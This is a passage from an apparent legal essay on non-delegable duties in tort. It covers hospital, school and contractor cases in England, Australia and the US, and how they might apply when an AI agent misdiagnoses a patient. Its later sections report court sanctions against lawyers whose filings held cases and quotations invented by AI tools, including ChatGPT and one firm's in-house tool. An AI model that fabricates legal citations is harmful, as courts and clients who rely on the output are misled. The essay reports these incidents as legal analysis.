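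He also worried that a wider duty might harm children in care. The council could let a child stay with her own parents or grandparents if that was best for her. If it were liable for any carelessness of theirs, it would have a financial reason to refuse.

The girl in *Armes* was extremely vulnerable and the council had legal responsibility for her, but she lost on non-delegable duty because of what the council had undertaken to do. She still won, because the court held by four votes to one that the council was vicariously liable. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) explains that the foster parents were not carrying on a business of their own.

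The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Iris Hughes v Rajendra Rattan* (2022). Rattan owned a dental practice in Kent. Hughes alleged that four of its dentists had treated her negligently. Rattan employed one of them, a trainee, and accepted vicarious liability for any negligence by the trainee. The other three were self-employed associates who made their own clinical decisions, carried their own insurance and could work elsewhere. Rattan's lawyer argued that the practice's dealings with Hughes had been "entirely administrative", and that it had only arranged for the associates to treat her.

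The court did not accept this. Before each course of treatment, Hughes had to sign a plan that named only Rattan as the dentist providing it. Rattan had a contract with the National Health Service to supply dental treatment, and he kept half the fees for the associates' work. His agreements with them also restricted them from treating the practice's patients after they left, including patients they had never met. The court found this restriction hard to reconcile with his claim that the patients were not his.

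Hughes could ask for a particular dentist but could not insist on one, so she did not control how Rattan performed his duty. The court thought it irrelevant that she could go to another practice, because nearly every outpatient can do the same.

The court held that Rattan would be liable for any negligence by the associates, although a trial had yet to decide whether there was any. According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the court also held that he was not vicariously liable for them. The associates were in business for themselves, but this did not change what Rattan owed his patients. Each had agreed to indemnify him, so he could hope to recover whatever he had to pay.

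### Schools and churches in Australia

Lord Sumption took much of his reasoning from Australia, where the High Court had been working on the problem since the early 1980s. In *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), the court held the federal government liable for an injury to a pupil at a school in the Australian Capital Territory, even though the state of New South Wales ran the school and supplied its teachers. Justice Mason thought it did not matter that the government could not direct those teachers, because children are immature and prone to mischief, and a body that sets up a school for them must ensure that somebody looks after them properly.

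Two years later, in *Kondis v State Transport Authority*, he offered a general test. A non-delegable duty arises when the defendant has taken charge of someone else or of their property, or is in a position that makes it specially responsible for keeping them safe. The other person must also be reasonably entitled to expect that someone will take care. This test is broader than Lord Sumption's list, most obviously because it covers property.

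*New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) concerned teachers who had abused their pupils. Most of the judges accepted that a school owes its pupils a non-delegable duty, but a differently composed majority held that the duty could not cover an intentional crime. On that view, a school might be liable if a teacher carelessly let a stranger assault a child, but not if the teacher assaulted the child himself. A judge in the court below made a similar suggestion in *Armes*. Lord Reed said that the same odd result "can hardly be right".

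The High Court of Australia overturned this part of *Lepore* in February 2026, in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese*. A priest had sexually assaulted the claimant in 1969, when the claimant was 13. The priest taught scripture at the claimant's school and invited boys to his house on Friday nights, where he gave them alcohol. The trial judge held the diocese vicariously liable. That ground was no longer available after *Bird v DP* confined vicarious liability to employers, and the state's appeal court then relied on *Lepore* to reject the non-delegable duty as well.

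Chamberlains' *How the High Court Redefined Institutional Duty of Care*, a law firm's commentary, reports that five of the seven judges found the diocese liable. Three of them wrote jointly that they could see no principled difference between the diocese and a school. The diocese had put the priest in his position and required him to get to know children well enough to instruct them. It knew that children were vulnerable, and nobody else could supervise him. Its duty was to ensure that reasonable care was taken to protect a child from foreseeable injury while the child was under a priest's care, supervision or control because of the priest's role.

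The *Lepore* majority had feared that such a duty would turn schools into insurers. The joint judgment answered that the duty-holder is liable only if it, or the person it relied on, has failed to take reasonable care, as a teacher or priest who assaults a child obviously has. Because the harm must also be foreseeable, the institution can usually do something to reduce the risk, such as inspecting unannounced or forbidding staff to be alone with children. But the claimant does not have to prove that the institution should have taken any particular precaution.

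The choice of doctrine changed the claimant's damages. The trial judge awarded him A$636,480, reasoning that the state's statutory limits on damages did not apply to vicarious liability for a deliberate assault. The High Court held that the limits did apply to breach of a non-delegable duty, and reduced the award to A$335,960.

### The American list

American courts have applied the doctrine more freely. *Maloney* lists duties that California had already recognised as non-delegable, including a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe, a general contractor's duty to build safely, and an employer's duty to obey the safety provisions of the Labor Code. It also lists the duties of companies that operate under a public franchise and the duty to take care over work that is likely to injure people unless someone takes special precautions.

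The court noted that California law on these duties generally agreed with the American Law Institute's second Restatement of torts. In Rath's case, it relied on two of the Restatement's rules, one on the upkeep of equipment that poses a risk of death or serious injury unless it is carefully maintained, and the other on precautions required by statute or regulation.

The Institute replaced these rules in May 2011, according to Day on Torts' *ALI Adopts Restatement Provision on Liability of Those Who Hire Independent Contractors* (2011). Sections 57 to 65 of the third Restatement keep the same basic arrangement, with exceptions to the ordinary contractor rule, including abnormally dangerous activities, work with a peculiar risk and precautions that the law requires.

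Traynor put the risk on Rath for practical reasons. She benefited from the car and chose the mechanic, and she could have insisted on one who was able to pay damages or had promised to indemnify her. Her insurance premiums were a proper cost of driving. Traynor described the doctrine as a way to ensure that people hurt by negligence had a defendant who could afford to compensate them.

If the purpose of a non-delegable duty is to ensure compensation, the case for imposing one is weaker when the injured person has another source of it. The California Supreme Court applied this reasoning to contractors' employees in *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993). A roofing company's worker was burned by hot tar and sued the owner of the building, and the court rejected his claim. Workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, already covered him, and the owner had in effect helped to pay for it through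 the price of the job. The worker could not sue his own employer in tort even if it had been careless, so it would have been strange to let him sue an owner who had not been careless.

*SeaBright Insurance v. US Airways* (2011) went further. An airline had hired a firm to maintain a luggage conveyor at San Francisco airport, and one of the firm's workers caught his arm in it. He said the conveyor lacked guards required by state safety regulations. The court held that a hirer is presumed to delegate to the contractor any tort duty to keep the workplace safe for the contractor's own employees, including a duty based on those regulations. The hirer can still be liable if it keeps control of the work and its use of that control contributes to the injury, or if it fails to warn the contractor of a concealed hazard.

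Washington has a similar rule, at least in some circumstances. In *Eylander v. Prologis Targeted U.S. Logistics Fund, LP* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether a landowner could delegate to an independent contractor the duty it owes visitors. Ballard Spahr, a law firm, reads the decision as confirming that a landowner can sometimes delegate the duty it owes to the contractor's own employees, though nobody had argued that the duty was non-delegable.

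These cases suggest that whether a duty is non-delegable depends on who it is owed to. A firm may be able to delegate responsibility for the safety of its contractor's staff but still be liable to a passer-by injured by the same work.

### Is it vicarious liability under another name?

Glanville Williams, a legal scholar, attacked the idea of non-delegable duties in a 1956 article. He complained that judges declared duties non-delegable without explaining why, and thought liability should rest with whoever was at fault. Contractors were often much richer than the people who hired them, so he doubted that the occasional insolvent contractor justified such complicated rules.

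Lady Hale thought his economic point was out of date, because large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors who may have little or no insurance. She also did not think it was a problem that the victim might have two defendants to sue, since the same is true of vicarious liability.

A related criticism is that courts use the doctrine to impose vicarious liability where the rules of vicarious liability would not allow it. There is good evidence for this. Courts used the employer's duty to avoid one restriction on vicarious liability, as Lady Hale acknowledged, and in the early hospital cases they avoided another. In *AA* the claimant needed the doctrine because *Bird* had ruled out vicarious liability.

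American sources treat non-delegable duties fairly openly as a form of vicarious liability. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), a model jury instruction, quote a court that called them "rules of vicarious liability". The 2025 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* puts them in its chapter on vicarious liability. Two of the judges in *Lepore* took the same view, which was part of their reason for keeping the duty narrow.

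English and Australian courts justify the duty on the ground that the defendant has assumed a responsibility that an ordinary hirer has not. Lord Sumption compared it to a contract. A private clinic that agrees to treat a patient normally promises that whoever treats her will be careful, so it is liable even if the careless person was an agency nurse. A public hospital does the same work without charging its patients, who depend on it in the same way and cannot check whom it hires.

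This explains the hospital and school cases well, but not *Maloney*. Rath had assumed no responsibility towards the driver in front, and the two had no relationship before the collision. Her liability rests on Traynor's arguments about who should bear the costs of driving, which are close to the usual arguments for vicarious liability. The criticism that the category lacks a unifying principle therefore seems right, though the reason may only be that the same name is used for two different doctrines.

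Even in the relationship cases, the victim's dependence explains why somebody should be responsible but does not always settle who. That depended on what the defendant had undertaken to provide, which the courts worked out from a statute in *Armes* and largely from paperwork in *Hughes*. Organisations therefore have some room to limit their duty by changing what they undertake. A practice owner might try to avoid Rattan's liability by naming the associate on the treatment plan instead of himself, but he would still have a contract with the National Health Service to provide the treatment, and he would probably still want to keep the patients.

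## Whether a non-delegable duty is broken when an AI agent does the work badly

In the decided cases on non-delegable duties, people did the work badly, so the court could always ask whether the mechanic, dentist or teacher had been careless. An AI agent can do the same work just as badly, but the law does not treat it as capable of carelessness.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement of January 2026 covered vicarious liability but not non-delegable duties. The final version discusses them, and *FutureProof* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, counts this discussion among the most important additions.

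### The hospital that buys a diagnostic tool

In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in England, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms one of the trust's patients. As Mandagere reports the example, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare it has taken responsibility for providing, which is the same reasoning as in the swimming case.

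The trust's own reasonable care does not protect it from liability. Mishcon de Reya summarise the Taskforce's view that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. A&O Shearman, another law firm, writes in *AI liability* that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

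None of this binds a court, though Mills & Reeve expect the statement to be highly influential. The conclusion is also not very surprising, since few lawyers would expect the trust to escape liability if it had sent its scans to an outside firm of radiologists and one of them had carelessly missed a tumour. The question is harder where software differs from an outside firm.

### Whether somebody has to have been careless

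When these commentaries describe a trust as liable without negligence, they mean without negligence by the trust. That leaves open whether the trust is liable if nobody was careless. The example seems to assume that the developer was careless, since the trust tries and fails to excuse itself by blaming the developer. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by describing the duty as covering harm caused by the negligence of whoever does the outsourced work.

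A patient could lose a claim based on the clinician's negligence and still win one based on the trust's own duty. Clyde & Co imagine a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong, and predict that the defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty and the claim fails. That argument concerns the clinician's negligence, for which the trust would be vicariously liable. It does not address a claim that the trust broke its own duty because the developer was careless. Clyde & Co also accept that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

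The disagreement matters in practice when the developer was careful too, which could easily happen. Any diagnostic system will miss some tumours, and its developer may know roughly how many without knowing which ones. Suppose the developer tested its system thoroughly, told customers the error rate and showed that the system missed fewer tumours than radiologists do. It was probably reasonable to release the system and to buy it. The system then misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. Mandagere notes the Taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

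The existing cases give the hospital a strong argument. The UK Supreme Court made the third party's negligence one of the five features in *Woodland*, and the judges in the Australian diocese case relied on the same requirement when they denied that they were turning institutions into insurers. If a hospital has to pay when everyone was careful, the duty begins to resemble strict liability, and courts have repeatedly refused to interpret it that way.

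The patient can reply that the requirement made sense because people did the work in all those cases. A swimming lesson could fall below the proper standard only if somebody taught or supervised it carelessly, so the courts did not need to separate careless people from substandard work. The hospital owes reasonable care in diagnosis. If the agent overlooks a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen, the patient has not received that care, whether or not anyone did something wrong beforehand.

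The second of the two Californian brake cases gives some support for this. The driver's excuse depended on proving that no reasonable inspection would have found the bad soldering. Suppose he had used an automated inspection system instead of a mechanic, and it had passed a visibly damaged brake line. He could not have proved that a reasonable inspection would have missed the damage, even if the makers of the system had been careful. The court did not consider such a case, but its test depends on the quality of the inspection as well as the conduct of the inspector.

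The purpose of the duty also favours the patient. Lady Hale's comparison of three schoolgirls can be extended to a fourth, whose school replaces the lifeguard with a camera system that should sound an alarm when a swimmer is in trouble. The system does not react, although any lifeguard would have. If liability requires a careless person, this girl may have no claim against her school, while the other three do, even though she depended on the school as much as they did. The courts developed the modern duty partly to stop outsourcing from depriving people of a claim in this way, and it would be odd to let automation do so.

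This makes the patient's argument the better one, but accepting it would still extend the law. Courts may prefer to help her more cautiously, by making carelessness easier to prove. Mandagere describes a principle from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), under which a court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach of duty made the case hard to prove. The Taskforce thinks this could apply if a developer should have recorded what went into its system but did not. Experts may also be able to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment, for instance by rerunning the system on altered inputs.

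It is unclear how far this helps when an agent is highly autonomous. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman emphasises that the Taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both may be right. When no user is involved, the developer is the obvious person to blame. But the more unpredictable the agent is, the harder it is to prove what the developer should have done differently, and better evidence does not help a patient if it shows that everyone was careful.

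### A contractor or a tool

A hospital might also argue that it bought equipment, as it might buy a scanner, rather than delegating anything, and that its only duty was to choose and maintain the equipment with reasonable care. The leading English authority for that argument is *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable for a badly made tool.

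*Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment* (Anderson, 1960) describes the case of Davie, a maintenance fitter who was knocking out a metal key with a hammer and a drift, a metal bar about a foot long. At the second blow, a particle flew off the drift into his eye. The metal was too hard because a reputable manufacturer had made the drift negligently. The manufacturer sold the drift to a reputable supplier, which sold it to Davie's employer. The employer had no reason to test the drift and had a proper system of maintenance. Davie won against the manufacturer but wanted his employer to be liable as well.

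He argued that his employer had a personal duty to provide proper tools and could not escape it by relying on someone else. A similar argument had succeeded for injured miners in 1938. Viscount Simonds replied that an employer might be liable for people to whom it had delegated its duty, but that buying a tool did not delegate anything to the manufacturer. Otherwise an employer would be liable for a careless act anywhere in a supply chain that might begin with someone mining the raw material on another continent.

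An AI agent comes from a chain of companies of this kind. If *Davie* applies, the hospital is not liable for the carelessness of any of them, and the patient has to find out which company was careless and prove her case against it.

The patient's better answer is that the employer in *Davie* and the hospital undertook different things. The employer had to take reasonable care that its staff had safe tools, such as the drift Davie used in his job, but it had never undertaken to make them. A hospital does undertake to diagnose its patients, and an agent that reads scans and sends people home is making the diagnosis. On this view, a scanner is equipment because it produces an image for somebody to interpret, while an agent that interprets the image does part of what the hospital undertook to do.

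Lord Reid's speech in *Davie* supports the distinction. He thought an employer was liable for a contractor who carried out the employer's personal duty by doing work that the employer's own staff might normally do. Reading scans fits that description. But Lord Reid added "at least if the negligent workmanship is discoverable by reasonable inspection", which could weaken the patient's claim. A hospital that tested the agent on old scans might discover that it often missed a certain kind of tumour, but would probably not discover an error the agent makes once in several thousand scans.

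Many products fall between a scanner and an agent that works alone. Software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to examine is closer to the scanner. But if the radiologist nearly always accepts the marks, the software does most of the diagnosis in practice. The Taskforce's example does not depend on a clinician being absent, so it seems to treat even a tool that clinicians use as part of how the hospital performs its duty. The patient's case is then easier when no clinician supervises the agent.

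How the hospital obtained the agent might also matter. Anderson pointed out that, on the reasoning in *Davie*, an employer that bought a drift from the manufacturer's stock would not be liable for the manufacturer's negligence. But if the manufacturer had run out and agreed to make one specially, the employer might well be liable, because the employer would have engaged someone to do a job. Anderson doubted that any sensible policy could justify the difference.

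The same difference would be hard to justify for software. A hospital would be liable for the developer's carelessness if it commissioned its own agent but not if it subscribed to a standard product, although its patients would depend on it equally in both cases. The way AI is usually sold also weakens the comparison with a drift. A manufacturer's work on a drift ends when it sells the tool, whereas a developer that runs the agent on its own computers and changes it from time to time provides a continuing service. That service looks more like the work of an outside laboratory, even if the parties call it a product in their contract.

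For these reasons a court would probably treat an agent that makes the diagnosis as a means of performing the hospital's duty, and hold the hospital liable if the company that built the agent was careless. The hospital's liability for carelessness further up the supply chain is less certain. The firm that trained a general-purpose model may never have heard of the hospital, and it is hard to say that the hospital entrusted its patients to that firm. However, if substandard performance is enough to break the duty, nobody has to trace the error back to a careless firm.

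### What Parliament changed for employees

*Davie* left injured workers in a weak position if the manufacturer had gone out of business or could not be found. Parliament responded with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If a defect in equipment injures an employee at work, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law also treats the injury as due to the employer's negligence. The employer can still try to recover from the third party, but any agreement that excludes or limits the employer's liability under the Act is void.

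The Act covers only personal injury to employees, so a hospital can still rely on *Davie* against a patient. The defect must also be due to a third party's negligence or other legal wrong. The worker does not have to identify the third party, which is useful when several companies contributed to an AI agent and it is unclear which of them made the mistake. But if the agent failed in a way that no reasonable developer could have prevented, the Act does not apply.

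It is also uncertain whether software counts as "equipment". The Act's definition includes "any plant and machinery, vehicle, aircraft and clothing", but the list is not complete. In *Coltman v Bibby Tankers* (1988), the House of Lords held that "equipment" covered a very large ship, and Lord Oliver read the word to include "every article of whatever kind" that an employer provides for its business. In *Knowles v Liverpool City Council* (1993), the Lords held that a flagstone that broke and injured the man laying it was equipment.

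The meaning of "equipment" came up again in *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025), in the County Court at Bristol. A solicitor was leaving her law firm's café when the handle of a fire door came off and hit her on the head. She did not allege that the firm had been negligent, so her case depended on the Act. Judge Berkley decided that an ordinary door was part of the building, not equipment, and dismissed the claim. Jackson and Ascough (2025), in *Defining "equipment" under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, describe the judgment as one of very few on the meaning of the word.

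One of his reasons is relevant to software. He contrasted the door, which played no part in giving legal advice, with a computer, a telephone and a lawyer's textbooks. An AI agent that does part of a firm's work is much more closely connected with the business than a door is. If judges look at what a thing is for, an agent should qualify.

However, Lord Oliver also spoke of "chattels", meaning movable physical things, and everything the courts have accepted so far has been a physical object. Software built into a machine should cause little difficulty, because a crane that drops its load owing to bad code is a defective crane. It is harder to treat an agent that the employer uses over the internet as a chattel. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's view that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective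 products. That Act has its own definitions and a different purpose, but an employer would certainly rely on the comparison. The worker could answer that Parliament meant to protect people from defects in whatever their employer gave them to work with, and that it should not matter whether the defect is in the hardware or the software.

### How well the agent has to perform

If a hospital can break its duty through an agent's bad performance alone, courts need a standard for judging that performance. They could compare the agent with a careful radiologist, with other systems the hospital could have used, or with whichever of these would have done better. The choice of standard matters most when the agent is safer than people on average.

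Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's patients have tumours. A careful radiologist would see 900 of the tumours on the scans, and the other 100 are hard to make out. Radiologists are not always careful, so they would miss 50 of the 900, along with 80 of the hard ones, for a total of 130. The agent misses 30 from each group, for a total of 60. A rival system at a similar price would have caught 20 of those 60: 5 that a careful radiologist would have seen and 15 hard ones.

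| How the court judges the agent | Missed tumours for which the hospital is in breach |
|---|---|
| Its overall error rate against that of radiologists | 0 of 60 |
| What the rival system would have caught on the same scan | 20 of 60 |
| What a careful radiologist would have seen on the same scan | 30 of 60 |
| Whichever of the two would have done better on the same scan | 45 of 60 |

If radiologists had read the scans, the hospital would have been in breach for 50 of the 130 tumours they missed.

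The hospital's best argument is its overall error rate. The hospital has more than halved the number of missed tumours and can fairly say that its patients are safer. But 30 patients had missed tumours that a careful radiologist would have seen. If a court accepted the hospital's argument, those patients would get no compensation, even though courts judge human doctors on how they handled the individual case.

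Judging the agent by the standard of a careful radiologist keeps that principle and still rewards the hospital for using a better system, because the number of breaches falls from 50 to 30. It is also not strict liability, because the hospital does not pay for the 30 hard tumours. A particular radiologist might have found some of them, but the patients were entitled only to reasonable care.

Comparing the system only with other systems gives a strange result. The hospital escapes liability for 25 tumours that a careful radiologist would have seen, because the rival system would have missed them too. If every system on the market missed the same kind of tumour, nobody would be liable for missing it. The comparison is more useful for the hard tumours, where it shows that the hospital could have done better by buying a different product.

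Taking the better of the two catches both kinds of failure, and English law may be moving towards this approach through the ordinary rules on professional negligence. Under the *Bolam* test, which Clyde & Co expect to remain central, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion can withstand logical analysis. The Taskforce thinks that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an AI system that is highly effective at finding tumours and, in Mills & Reeve's account, available at reasonable cost. If so, a careful radiologist in future would use good software and find some of the tumours that are hard to see today.

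This higher standard looks harsh in the example, since the agent misses far fewer tumours than the radiologists do, yet the hospital is in breach for 45 tumours with the agent and 50 with radiologists. But the same standard would apply to a hospital that refused to use AI. Its patients could complain about the tumours that a reasonably priced system would have found, so its breaches would rise well above 50. The court would have to ask which systems were available when the hospital made its choice, because a hospital cannot be at fault for failing to buy a system that did not yet exist.

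For now, the most defensible minimum standard is a careful radiologist's reading of the same scan. It is fairly easy to apply because an expert can look at the scan, though one who already knows about the tumour may find it easier to see. Comparing the AI with a rival system requires running the scan through the version of the rival that was on sale at the time. Under either standard, the patient must still prove that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference to her.

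### Why strangers usually fall outside the duty

Most people an AI agent might harm are not the deployer's patients or pupils. The English relationship cases do not cover strangers, who have no earlier connection with the defendant from which a court could infer a promise of protection. The defendant owes strangers the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and can often meet it by choosing a competent contractor. If courts made that duty non-delegable too, little would remain of the rule that people are not liable for their contractors' negligence. The Singapore homeowners, for example, would have had to pay their neighbours for the builder's mistakes, however carefully they had chosen the builder.

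This is a good reason to limit the duty, but it is less persuasive when there is no contractor to sue. Someone injured by an AI agent may find it hard to show that the developer was careless or owed them a duty. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable uses. A&O Shearman also note that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

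So strangers may need a claim against the deployer more than patients do, and have less chance of getting one. A court could not fix this by applying *Woodland* generously, because the duty in that case rests entirely on dependence on the defendant's care. It would have to accept Traynor's reasoning in *Maloney* that someone who benefits from a risky activity should bear its cost. English law comes closest to this in the other group of cases, on hazardous work. Mandagere's list of non-delegable duties from the statement includes one for operations that create dangers for people using the highway.

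### The three cases

It is settled in England that the hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, and that a contractor's carelessness in treating them can break it. If the patient proves that the developer's carelessness caused the agent to miss her tumour, she should win. The Taskforce takes this view, and it follows from the existing cases, although the hospital could still try to rely on *Davie*.

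If the developer was careful, her claim depends on the argument that substandard work is enough to breach the duty. If that argument is accepted, she wins if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour, and probably loses if it was hard to spot. The hospital cannot use the defence that Clyde & Co describe, because no clinician considered the agent's answer and reasonably relied on it. She may not need the non-delegable duty, because nobody at the hospital oversaw the agent's outputs. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce regards a professional's failure to oversee an AI system's outputs as likely to be negligent.

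The server case is much easier. The cloud provider and the people whose documents leaked have no claim under this doctrine, and that answer is about as settled as any in the area. The provider is a business that the firm never undertook to protect, and the people whose documents leaked had no relationship with the firm. Even Justice Mason's wider Australian test, which extends to people who take charge of someone else's property, does not cover the firm, because the provider, not the firm, was looking after the documents.

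The residents in the chlorine case are strangers too, so they cannot rely on the relationship that *Woodland* requires. They would have to show that handling chlorine is dangerous enough to fall within the cases on hazardous work or one of the wider American categories. If they succeeded and no human had been careless, the company would raise the same objection as the hospital. The residents would then have to persuade the court that an agent can break the duty by doing what no careful operator would do.

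A worker at the plant who breathed the gas would have a stronger claim in England. The company owes its employees a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, and an agent that controls the valves is part of that system. If the developer was careless, the worker could also use the 1969 Act, because software that runs a chlorine store is easier to describe as part of the "plant and machinery" than an office assistant is. If everybody was careful, the Act does not apply, and whether the company has broken its common law duty is as uncertain as it is for the hospital.

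## Professional and regulatory duties that stay with the firm

Tort law has not settled whether a hospital breaches its duty when software makes a mistake. Responsibility is clearer in some regulated work, because a written rule assigns it to a particular person or firm. Courts have applied such rules most often to lawyers who filed documents citing cases that an AI model made up.

### A lawyer's signature

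Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign most papers that a client files in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the claims have a proper basis in fact and law.

The leading case on who is responsible for the signature is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had signed papers in a copyright suit over a film script, alleging that the defendants forged his client's signature. The trial judge found that the allegation had no factual basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly. The judge ordered LeFlore's law firm to pay $100,000 and later moved half of that sum to LeFlore. Eight of the nine justices held that the rule, as then worded, allowed a judge to punish the lawyer who signed but not his firm.

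Justice Scalia wrote that Rule 11 departs from the common law's usual assumption that people can delegate. A lawyer cannot let "some trusted subordinate" decide whether a paper is sound, because the signature means that the lawyer has personally judged it. The rule was meant to impress on the signer "his personal, nondelegable responsibility". Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a paper has the same responsibility.

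A lawyer's duty when signing a document differs from a non-delegable duty in tort. The Californian driver Ramona Rath could leave all the work on her brakes to a mechanic, but she was liable if he did it badly. A lawyer who signs a document has to do some of the work personally, but does not breach the duty if a reasonable check misses an error.

In *Pavelic*, the firm also escaped the penalty because the duty was so personal. The defendants had argued that firms would monitor their lawyers more closely if judges could punish the firms. Justice Scalia thought that a lawyer who knew he would bear the whole penalty would take more care. Justice Marshall, dissenting, wanted trial judges to be free to choose whether to punish the firm. Rule 11's drafters moved towards Marshall's view in 1993, and the rule now makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances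 are exceptional.

### Invented cases in court filings

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs. One of them had asked ChatGPT for supporting case law, at one point telling it to write the ruling he wanted as if it were the judge. He checked none of the results, which included invented quotations and a nonexistent case. The other four did not know he had used AI. Two of them had not read the briefs, a junior lawyer had made only the minor edits expected of him, and the local lawyer who filed the briefs had read them without checking the citations.

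The judge found all five lawyers in breach. The local lawyer was in breach because, "by blindly relying on his co-counsel, he delegated a nondelegable duty". She fined the lawyer who used ChatGPT $5,000, the two who had read nothing $3,000 each and the local lawyer $1,000. The junior lawyer received only a public reprimand.

She objected only to using AI without understanding it or checking the results. Their own firm's ban on AI did not help two of the lawyers, because it did not bind lawyers from other firms who worked on the same briefs, and nothing showed how the firm enforced it. She ordered the firm's managing member to introduce procedures for verifying citations and to file a description of them with the court. A deployer that instructs its agent to ask permission, but never checks whether it does, is relying on a similar policy.

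These duties apply even if the firm built the AI tool itself. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rulings, describes a 2025 Wyoming case in which a firm's in-house AI tool invented eight cases. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted the filings $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined the other lawyers $1,000 each for signing without adequate review.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a lawyer filed a brief in the Fifth Circuit with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The appeal was over whether her firm had investigated a claim properly before suing. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid about using AI. It had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped it because existing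 rules already required accurate filings.

A firm can still sometimes avoid punishment by showing that it took reasonable precautions. *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, dealt with invented citations in two motions filed for a former head of the state's prisons. According to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off the case*, the judge did not punish the firm because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Ropes & Gray note that she used the court's inherent powers because Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. The rule's presumption that firms share responsibility therefore did not apply either. A hospital with a non-delegable duty to its patients could not avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

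England has no equivalent of Rule 11, but lawyers there owe similar duties to the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court decided two referrals together. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI tools for her research, but the court thought she had either used them or invented the cases deliberately. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and the client's side had attributed one fake decision to the judge dealing with the application.

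The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for relying on a trainee's work. It referred the barrister and a solicitor from each case to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The law centre had a practice of not checking barristers' citations.

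The court also told managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of barristers) to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that their lawyers understood and complied with these duties. It said it would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

In all these cases, someone had at least put their name to the document. If a firm let an agent research, write and file briefs under a lawyer's name without anyone reading them, even an accurate brief would be a problem on Scalia's account of the signature, because the lawyer would have certified a judgment that he or she never made.

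### Financial firms and their suppliers

Financial regulation lets firms hand over much more of their work. Under the outsourcing rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff cannot delegate their own responsibility. Since January 2025, Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has similarly kept banks, insurers and other financial firms fully responsible when they buy computing services from others. They must assess the suppliers, keep a register of the contracts and plan how to replace any supplier that supports an important function. An agent that a developer runs for a bank on the developer's own computers would normally count as such a computing service.

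Under these rules, a firm cannot excuse a breach by blaming its supplier. Suppose an investment firm has to give its customers suitable advice, and an agent it bought from a developer gives unsuitable advice. The firm has broken the suitability rule, even if the developer was responsible for the agent's error. The excuse would not arise if the firm had built the agent itself, because there would be no supplier to blame.

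The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026), published in July, considers how well the regulator's rules would cope with autonomous agents. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study AI in retail financial services. The FCA expects firms and consumers to hand more decisions to AI systems that can start transactions and carry them out within agreed limits. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists outsourcing and accountability among the issues that will need careful analysis when agents act for firms or customers. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, another law firm's commentary, Mills found the existing framework broadly sound but expected it to come under strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

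Within that framework, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a business, and the FCA can penalise executives who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

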